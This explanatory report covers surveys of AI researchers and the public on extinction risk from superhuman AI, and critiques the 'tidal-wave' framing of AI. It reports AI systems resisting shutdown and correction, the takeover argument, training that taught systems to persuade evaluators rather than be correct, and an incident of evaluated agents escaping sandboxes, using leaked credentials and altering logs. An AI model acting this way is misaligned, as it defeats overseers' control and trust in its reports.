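# Public and Expert Opinion on Superhuman AI as an Existential Threat, and the Effect of Tidal-Wave Framing on Policy

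## What is claimed about superhuman AI, and how opinion on it is measured

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some AI researchers regard such a system as an existential threat, meaning a possible cause of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Others think the danger is remote, or that discussing it distracts from the harm AI already causes. Pollsters and academics have surveyed researchers, forecasters and the public about the threat for roughly a decade. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because the surveys ask different groups different questions.

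### The argument that superhuman AI could end human control

A blunt version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (December 2024) first argues that AI will not stop at the human level. It cites programs that play the board game Go, which went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) raised the usual doubt, that superintelligence was remote and progress had slowed. That doubt is now much weaker because the slowdown did not last.

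MIRI argues that very capable systems will also pursue goals, meaning that they will keep changing the world to bring about one long-term outcome, whatever gets in the way. They need not feel or desire anything. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board, finding another plan when its opponent blocks the first. Companies want the same persistence in systems that do long jobs, because long jobs run into obstacles. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks it debatable whether every highly capable system must work this way, but expects developers to build ones that do, since they could be worth a lot of money. Brookings objected that AI models are tools and do nothing unless people tell them to, but granted that a very capable tool with badly specified instructions could be extremely dangerous.

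The next claim is that training may not instil the goals that the developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The reward can be a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

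Few people deny that such failures occur, but there is dispute about how serious they are. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would threaten nobody. He adds that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand moral instructions rather well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give every living human a tumour to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible reasons. MIRI replies to this sort of evidence that a system can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without holding the values it expresses, and a refusal in a chat window doesn't rule that out.

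The reason to expect a capable AI system with an unintended goal to be worse than a nuisance is **instrumental convergence**, the idea that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many different agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the clearest example, since a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. Money, computing power and information also help with most goals. So does keeping the goal itself, because a system retrained for a new purpose will no longer work toward the old one. Such a system therefore has a reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown and correction, whatever its final goal.

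Thorstad thinks this conflates several claims of very different strength. An agent may find power useful without seeking it, and may seek some power without seeking enough to permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Tarsney defends part of the idea. He models an agent as always picking the option with the highest expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability) and shows that power is a convergent aim for such agents. But he also shows that ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its final goals, which limits the idea's predictive value. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case the warnings are about.

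MIRI argues that such a system would succeed because of its speed, and compares the contest to one between a modern army and an eleventh-century army. Bengio and colleagues put more weight on factors people control: how critical the systems the AI touches are, what resources it can reach, and what it is permitted to do.

In MIRI's argument, a superintelligence would not need to hate people to destroy them, just as builders bear no grudge against the crabgrass they destroy on a construction site. This differs from the familiar film story in which machines become hostile and fight humans for control, but MIRI still expects conflict. It thinks a superintelligence would compete with humans for resources and treat them as possible rivals, if only because humans could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

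Some well-known critics object less to these steps than to the attention they receive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper on sceptics' arguments in the popular media, cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who has questioned how seriously anyone should take such worries, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted the focus on present problems. A person can share that complaint and still give extinction a probability well above zero, so surveys need separate questions to measure the two opinions.

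### What the questions ask

The most direct way to measure opinion is to ask people for a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People in the field call such an answer a person's P(doom). It can only be a judgement. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, notes that there is no set of closely comparable past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so both sides rely on loose analogies.

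Pollsters more often ask the public about worry. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a series of American surveys, which included a question taken from the polling firm YouGov on how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, with answers from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned". The same project also asked people whether they agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The two questions measure different things, because worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is, and people can worry a good deal about something unlikely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that answers to their own questions about which AI scenarios deserve concern cannot show whether a respondent was thinking of probability or severity.

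Other questions compare AI with other dangers. The best-known wording comes from a one-sentence public statement of 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who agree with it treat AI as a serious danger but don't rank it against the other two. Polls also measure **salience**, which is how much an issue matters to people when they decide how to vote, compared with other issues such as prices or health care. Pollsters ask people to name the most important problem facing the country or to rank a list of issues. Other questions measure support for a policy, such as a pause in development or a licence for large models, and the answers depend a good deal on whether the question mentions the policy's drawbacks.

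A hypothetical survey respondent, a nurse called Ruth, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5% and says she is "very concerned" about it. She ranks AI tenth among a dozen national issues, and she favours a pause in the development of more powerful systems.

Ruth's answers are consistent. They would conflict only if she had put the risk at zero and then given that risk as her reason for wanting a pause. Five per cent is one chance in twenty, and she would not let her children board an aircraft with those odds. With about eight billion people alive, it comes to an average of 400 million deaths, which is enough to justify her concern. She ranked AI tenth because she was asked what matters to her now, and her rent went up in March and her hospital is short of staff. She supports a pause because, as far as she can see, it would do her little harm and might lower a risk she finds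 too high. Depending on which of her answers it used, a newspaper could report that people think extinction unlikely, that they are alarmed, that they do not much care, or that they want AI development to stop.

### Reading the percentages

Many surveys ask about extinction and disempowerment together, although they are different outcomes. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. Humanity might survive such a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists dystopia and the complete marginalisation of humanity, both irreversible, among the possible results. A researcher who gives 1% to extinction and another 4% to permanent disempowerment will answer "5%" to the question that Grace and colleagues asked. Reporting that answer as a 5% chance of extinction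 overstates the researcher's estimate fivefold.

Probabilities also differ in what they assume. A conditional probability assumes that some condition holds, while an unconditional one covers every possibility, including that nobody ever builds the system. If a person thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, the 20% is conditional, and the unconditional probability of catastrophe from superhuman AI is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, but only if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. This is a **conditional warning** that disaster will follow if people build a certain system, which they may or may not do.

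The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same arithmetic to the whole argument. In Thorstad's summary, he breaks it into six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) powerful goal-directed systems become feasible, (2) there are strong incentives to build them, (3) aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, (4) some of the misaligned ones seek power over humans, (5) this grows into the disempowerment of all humanity, and (6) such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith conditions each premise on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply, and modest disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives every premise 80% arrives at about 26% for the conclusion, while someone who gives each 95% arrives at about 74%.

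Some forecasters are asked to assume that a global catastrophe occurs and estimate the chance that AI would be the cause. Mandel reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put that chance at 41% in July 2023. The figure does not measure how likely a catastrophe is. The time limit also affects what an estimate means, since some questions stop at 2100 or after a hundred years and others have no end date.

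Survey results also depend on how the answers are summarized. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. Suppose five researchers give 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the last researcher had said 12% instead of 82%, the median would still be 5% but the mean would fall to 6%. On the question quoted above, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Neither figure represents a consensus. The median is closer to a typical respondent's answer, while the mean also reflects the views of a very worried minority, which a government might reasonably want to know about.

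### Who answered

In a random sample, also called a probability sample, the pollster draws names by chance from a list, such as one of addresses, and everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys online, usually for small payments. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (Pew Research Center, 2023) compares the two methods. In June and July 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults through three probability-based panels, one of them its own, and three opt-in suppliers. It then compared the results on 28 subjects, including voting and health, with high-quality government figures. On average, the opt-in samples were off by twice as much as the probability-based panels.

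Careless or dishonest respondents are one source of polling error, and they distort results most when the true figure is small. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans seemed to think the Holocaust was a myth, which was almost certainly wrong. If 5% of a population holds an extreme view, and a tenth of the sample picks "yes" or "no" at random, the poll will show about 9.5%. Questions about human extinction are open to the same error.

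Random sampling doesn't guarantee an accurate survey either. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that the label "probability-based" no longer tells a reader whether a survey is accurate. They work for a firm that does both probability and non-probability sampling, so they have an interest in the matter, but an obvious problem supports their argument. Pollsters can choose whom to contact at random, but they can't control who replies. If people who reply hold different opinions from those who decline, the result suffers from **non-response bias**, which a poll's reported margin of error does not cover.

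Surveys of experts face the same difficulty. Grace and colleagues emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. They kept the invitation vague about the subject, offered $50, and found no sign that respondents were unusual in ways that would change the results much. This is somewhat reassuring, but worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply, or those tired of the subject more likely to ignore the email, and the views of the 85% who didn't reply are unknown.

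The problem is worst with a self-selected audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares, the president of MIRI, had co-written. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed the forms both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk before the talk was about 50%, against the researchers' 5% on nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares say this is likely due to self-selection and to a clause they had added, which asked people to assume that companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The survey can measure how the event changed attendees' views, but its results can't be generalized to Americans, or even to people at Harvard.

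"Experts" covers at least four groups. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. Most of these researchers build or study AI systems for a living and, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, have no special skill at forecasting. Kestin and Soares suggest that knowing the technical difficulties could raise such researchers' risk estimates, while having chosen the career could lower them. Safety researchers know the argument best, but many chose the field because the argument had already convinced them. Staff at AI companies see new models before anyone else, but their jobs and shares depend on the technology.

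The remaining group is forecasters. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Most of those predictions were on questions that resolve within a few years, and it is unknown how far the skill carries over to the year 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought superforecasters together with specialists in the various dangers and gave both groups incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

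## The picture of AI as a tidal wave

People who warn about superhuman AI often compare it to a tidal wave. Tidal-wave framing presents advanced AI as a vast outside force that will arrive whatever people decide, so they can only prepare, flee or ride it. A reader can accept all of this from the word "tsunami" without noticing that it combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

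### The tsunami of February 2026

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In February 2026 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, on Kamath's podcast, that the technical work of controlling AI had gone a little better than he expected and public awareness a little worse. "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us," he said, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). He said it was close enough to see on the horizon, yet people kept explaining it away as "a trick of the light". Headline writers soon dropped the "as if", as in Free Press Journal's *‘AI Tsunami’ Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026).

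Amodei complained that governments had not acted on the risks because the public had not grasped them. He wanted governments to act, though he also told Kamath that he favours regulation that doesn't slow the technology down.

The same month, in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, the columnist Peggy Noonan imagined her readers on a beach, watching the wave and thinking "It's huge," "We can't stop it," and "Should we run? Which way?" She had been reading a long essay by Amodei and a shorter one by Matt Shumer, an AI executive and investor. Unlike the people on the beach in Amodei's version, Noonan's believe in the wave, but believing in it doesn't help them. She ends by asking whether there is any safe ground to reach or whether the land is flat all around.

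In Noonan's picture, AI will arrive whatever anyone decides, it comes from outside society, it is too big for ordinary institutions to handle, and people can only prepare for it. Amodei's remark on the podcast commits him only to the claim that something very large will arrive soon.

### Earlier waves and floods

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar built their 2023 book *The Coming Wave* around this image. They begin with the flood myths of Manu, Gilgamesh and Noah, then describe real walls of water as "unstoppable, uncontrollable, uncontainable". They write that almost every important invention follows a "seemingly immutable law" by which it becomes cheaper and easier to use and spreads everywhere. They say the next wave consists of AI and synthetic biology, and that containing it appears to be "not possible".

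Suleyman and Bhaskar's argument is more cautious than their imagery. They say they want to ask why containment might be impossible and what would follow if it were, and they propose ways to attempt it. Air University's review of *The Coming Wave* found that the book overstates the threat and that Suleyman admits his containment options are unrealistic.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compares computer performance to a slowly rising flood in a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and social interaction is among the peaks. The lowlands flooded long ago, and Moravec expected the peaks to follow within about half a century and suggested that people build arks.

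In Moravec's landscape, nobody decides how fast the water rises, but the same paper describes thirty years in which it hardly rose, for entirely human reasons. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the ones AI researchers used stayed at around a million instructions per second. Military funding fell after the Vietnam War, and when money returned in the 1980s, more research groups had to share it, so they bought cheaper computers. Moravec took this as a reason to expect rapid progress once the money came back. This history also means that funding decisions can hold back AI progress for a generation.

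### War stories, and warnings with an "if" in them

Fiction pictured AI as an enemy rather than a tidal wave long before anyone had a useful AI system. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave the world the word "robot", manufactured workers rise against their owners and kill every human but one. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network decides that all people are a threat and sets out to exterminate them. In conflict stories like these, people can fight back and may be able to prevent the war. The heroes of the 1991 sequel destroy the research that would have produced the network, but in the 2003 sequel they learn that they only postponed it, so the films differ on whether the war is inevitable.

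*Scary Robots* (2019), a nationally representative survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, measured how the British public responded to eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. People knew the narratives about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two narratives, one in which AI makes life easier and one in which it makes life longer, excited people more than they worried them. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots.

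The survey records opinion from before ChatGPT and the arguments that followed. Its respondents already felt they had no control over how AI developed. Some put this down to the power of companies and governments, and others said that technology advances whatever people do. Part of the British public thought of AI as something like a wave years before Amodei mentioned a tsunami.

Reporters still tell the conflict story. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, discusses an incident in which AI agents under evaluation got past the barriers meant to isolate them, used leaked credentials to reach the servers of the company Hugging Face, and tampered with the logs of their actions. Reporters wrote of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency". Sinha objects that such metaphors present software as a character in a drama and misdirect both public concern and the law. Archer and Suhendra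 (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also reject the rogue story but grant that the systems pose risks. They are right to separate the two, because software that enters another company's servers and alters the logs is a serious problem whether or not it is called "rogue".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, gives a conditional warning, unlike either of these pictures. It predicts a worse outcome than anything in Noonan's column, but only if someone builds superhuman AI. MIRI demands a halt, which would make no sense if AI were as unstoppable as a tsunami. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful that humans can refuse to build superhuman AI than many executives who expect it to go well, which people who call them fatalists have missed.

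Amodei (2026) uses all three pictures in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that Noonan had been reading. He calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", which is the language of the wave. He also wants a "battle plan" to defeat the risks, which comes from the war story. Yet he tells readers to avoid "doomerism", and says that the belief in inevitable doom is both false and self-fulfilling. He writes that humanity's survival will depend on its character and determination.

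Amodei thinks that powerful AI is close to certain to arrive and that its result is open. These views are consistent, just as a ship's crew can be sure a storm is coming without knowing whether the ship will sink. He also hedges on timing, since AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast" as he imagines. But his point about self-fulfilling beliefs raises a problem for him. If believing in doom helps to bring it about, then believing that powerful AI is inevitable may help to bring about powerful AI, because a developer who expects everyone else to build it has a reason to build it first.

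### Whether anyone could stop it

Some of Amodei's case for inevitability is rhetoric. He writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humans invented the transistor, or perhaps from when they learned to control fire. Nobody could test that claim, and it would apply equally to every electronic device, including those that governments have banned.

Amodei's argument from competition is much better. He says the method for building powerful AI is simple and mostly requires data and computing power. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop. The technology would be worth trillions of dollars a year and bring a large military advantage. He concludes that stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable".

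Suppose three companies are each about two years from building superhuman AI. If one stops, the other two will still build it in about two years, so each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change almost nothing. Yet nobody would build it if all three stopped. This is a familiar kind of trap (Amodei uses the word himself), and people escape such traps through agreements and laws that bind everyone at once. A single company's inability to prevent superhuman AI is therefore a reason for joint action. It would be a reason to accept superhuman AI as inevitable only if joint action were impossible.

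In its constitution for Claude, a document on how its models should think and behave, Anthropic justifies its own existence by reasoning that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Without that assumption of inevitability, the case for joining the race is much harder to make. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who also worries about catastrophe, complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei ends up committed to racing and rules out doing much else simply because others will go ahead.

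Amodei thinks states could not agree and then check on one another, but he wants democracies to deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies. He estimates that this would hold autocracies back by a few years, until they could make their own chips and equipment, and give democracies time to build more carefully. He says in a footnote that export controls on chips seem mostly to work. If he is right, officials in Washington can change when powerful AI arrives in a rival country and who controls it, which they could not do with a tidal wave.

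His argument supports the claim that a permanent worldwide stop would be very hard to enforce. This is a strong political judgement, but the facts behind it can change. The spread of nuclear weapons is a partial counterexample both to it and to the "immutable law" in *The Coming Wave*. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or more countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but after decades of treaties, inspections and pressure, nine have it today. AI is harder to restrict in one important way, because a model can earn its owner billions, while a bomb earns nothing. It is also easier to restrict in one way, at least for now, because the most powerful systems need chips that very few factories can make.

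In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, disputes the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and describes a "manufacture of inevitability" through repetition and money. O'Sullivan argues that when executives announce that human-level AI is coming, investors fund it and researchers join the laboratories that seem to be building the future. Governments then hold off on regulation for fear of hampering their own companies. Other approaches to AI are left without enough support, which leaves fewer alternatives to the future the executives predicted.

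This mechanism is plausible, and Moravec's thirty stagnant years suggest that money matters as much as O'Sullivan thinks. O'Sullivan also points out that forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades ever since the middle of the last century, and that the date has always slipped. That was once a fair reason for doubt, but it is weak evidence now, given how quickly AI systems have improved in the past year.

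O'Sullivan and Amodei describe much the same race. Each company speeds up because it fears a less careful rival, and each country does so because it fears the other. O'Sullivan calls this a paranoid logic that people have chosen and could abandon, whereas Amodei sees no way to persuade everyone to abandon it together.

Governments also describe AI as inevitable. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany as "sociotechnical imaginaries", the shared pictures of the future that institutions act on. All four strategies presented AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, then called on national leaders to steer it. The governments proposed very different paths and put large sums behind them. If that money affects what gets built, as the governments evidently hoped, then at most the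 arrival of some kind of AI was inevitable.

### Where the wave comes from

The claim that AI comes from outside society is the weakest part of the picture. Amodei runs one of the few companies building the systems he warns about, whereas a seismologist who warns of a tsunami did not cause the earthquake.

O'Sullivan's account of events at OpenAI in November 2023 shows that the course of a leading AI company depended on a few directors, its main funder and its staff. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Many employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, the main funder, had no formal control over the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned.

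E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). This changes the meaning of the word. A society that outthinks each of its members is different from a single AI system that does so, and the existence of such societies is little evidence of how such an AI would behave. His point about separation is still useful, because people supply the data and the money and choose what the systems may do.

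The image describes most people's position more accurately. Noonan's readers have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI, so to them AI does come from outside. Amodei told Kamath that he was uncomfortable with how much power had gathered in a few companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident", and Fortune (2026) compared this to the Gilded Age, when railway companies could reset clocks across a continent. The remedy for having no say is political, but picturing AI as a wave makes that hard to see.

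### Whether the story serves the companies

Noonan sees in Amodei's essay "the warning that offloads responsibility", which she thinks AI executives are good at. O'Sullivan says talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms and makes the companies look indispensable, by suggesting that only they understand the danger and so they should manage it. He says it also suggests that investors need not ask when companies building humanity's last invention will turn a profit. He dismisses Anthropic's concern for safety as theatre. Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and by treating technical progress as a law of nature.

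Kamath put a version of this to Amodei, who rejected it. He said that warning people your product could be dangerous is "not an effective marketing strategy" and that regulation holds Anthropic back commercially. Kamath suggested that regulation might also keep out new competitors. Amodei replied that SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, requires companies to disclose their safety tests but exempts any with less than $500 million in annual revenue. By his count, it binds Anthropic and three or four others. He asked people to judge companies by what they do.

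The reply about SB 53 is good, since a law written to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to exempt them. His claim about commercial interest is less convincing. His essay says that Anthropic's valuation grew more than sixfold in the year it openly disagreed with the US government about AI policy, which he offers as evidence that a company can speak its mind and survive. This doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money, but they don't seem to have deterred investors.

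Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story doesn't fit the history. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the warnings of Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. O'Sullivan traces the idea to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, and then to a small group of enthusiasts in the 1980s and 1990s. In his account, it spread because effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through calculation, funded it and placed people in government. This explanation differs from corporate self-interest, though both could be partly right. The companies seem to have adopted an existing story and found some of it useful.

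The tidal-wave picture is useful to AI companies because it presents AI as inevitable. If AI is dangerous but coming anyway, a company that considers itself careful can argue that careful people should build it first. If everyone instead agreed that the danger meant nobody should build it, that company would go out of business. The critics' charge of self-interest is therefore fairly strong against executives who use the picture, but weak against MIRI, whose proposals would eliminate the industry's main product. A motive also doesn't show whether a warning is true, since floods happen even though insurers profit from the fear of them.

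### Whether institutions can cope

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to the tidal wave picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that utopian and dystopian visions both make the mistake of treating AI as something like a separate species. The word "normal" has caused confusion, so they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Electricity, for example, transformed the world as people rebuilt factories, homes and laws around it.

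*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) develops this into a chart with two axes. One axis is how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable system and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the slowness of organisations. Many AI executives are high on the first and low on the second, a position that Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism. They place some of the industry's fiercest critics there too, because these critics also assume that none of the bottlenecks will hold, and so concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. Other people recognise the bottlenecks but want to keep every existing institution as it is. The missing quadrant is for people who take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

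Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says that superintelligence will quickly cure almost every disease. A sceptic answers that discovering drugs was never the main obstacle, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but ask whether people could speed up trials without making them less safe. On their view, people can rebuild institutions while the technology is arriving, whereas in the tidal-wave picture institutions can only withstand it or fail.

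Amodei accepts that old companies adopt technology slowly, so he expects AI to take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, even if the technology is ready sooner. But he thinks such delays "merely buy us time". Companies are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, he says, and start-ups will either help the slow ones or replace them. AI also adapts in a way that electricity did not. When users find a task that a model does badly, its developer can train the next version on that task, often within months, so weaknesses that might have protected someone's job soon disappear.

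He also gives evidence, perhaps unintentionally, of why institutions fail. American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic proposed, and he blames the amount of money at stake. This failure is the ordinary kind that comes from lobbying and commercial pressure, and it happened before any superhuman system existed to overwhelm anyone.

People mean different things by preparing for AI. Shumer, as Noonan quotes him, tells workers to use the best models in their jobs and get comfortable with constant change, which leaves each person to adapt on their own. Kapoor and colleagues want society as a whole to prepare. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say alignment, the work of making systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is only part of what is needed. Amodei adds progressive taxation, better data on lost jobs and laws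 that force companies to disclose their tests. Even in a real tsunami, the number of deaths depends heavily on sea walls, sirens and where people were allowed to build. Preparing society for AI is worthwhile whether or not anyone could stop it, and doesn't require giving up on slowing it.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation helps build the next. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But if self-improvement were fast enough, AI systems could change more in a few months than a legislature can respond to in years, and the claim that AI is too big for ordinary institutions would be much closer to the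 truth.

Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models to measure improvement directly.

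## What surveys of AI researchers find

In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable at 5% or more. In another large survey, from 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers for the one thing that most worried them about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

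### Four ways to ask about extinction

Grace and colleagues carried out the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues in 2022. They answered in October 2023, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* did not publish the paper until October 2025.

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about a catastrophic outcome. For one, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

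Each respondent got one of three versions of the other question at random. In the basic version, they estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. Another version added "within the next 100 years". The last replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
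|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median answer to the loss-of-control version was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should roughly agree. Naming a way for the disaster to happen probably made it easier to imagine. The doubling also exaggerates the difference between the groups. People like round numbers, so the median tends to jump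 from 5% to 10% once more than half of a group answers at least 10%. That share was 47% in the group asked about any route and 51% in the group asked about loss of control.

The question about long-run effects produced a mean of only 9%, against 16.2% for the basic version. This is surprising because the question assumes that very capable AI exists, which should raise the estimates. If AI ever causes extinction, it will most likely be very capable AI. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have discouraged them from giving a very large number to the worst one. The wording therefore affects the mean but has little effect on the median.

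The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT launched in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, and over that period the date by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. It's a little suspicious that the estimate of the danger didn't move. Perhaps many respondents write 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible", and would not defend it against 3% or 8%.

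Respondents' forecasts were inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2047. For every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing, the answer was 2116.

Other teams have found lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 machine learning researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might agree or disagree with that statement, depending on what they take "plausible" to mean.

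Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. That trait is a central step in the argument for catastrophe. More than half of respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% of those who answered a separate question wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A person can consistently think that most public fears are confused and want more work on the rest.

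### One worry each

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, wanted to learn what researchers care about without asking them to predict anything. In the summer of 2024, the UCL team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses. This population is broader than the one Grace and colleagues used because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

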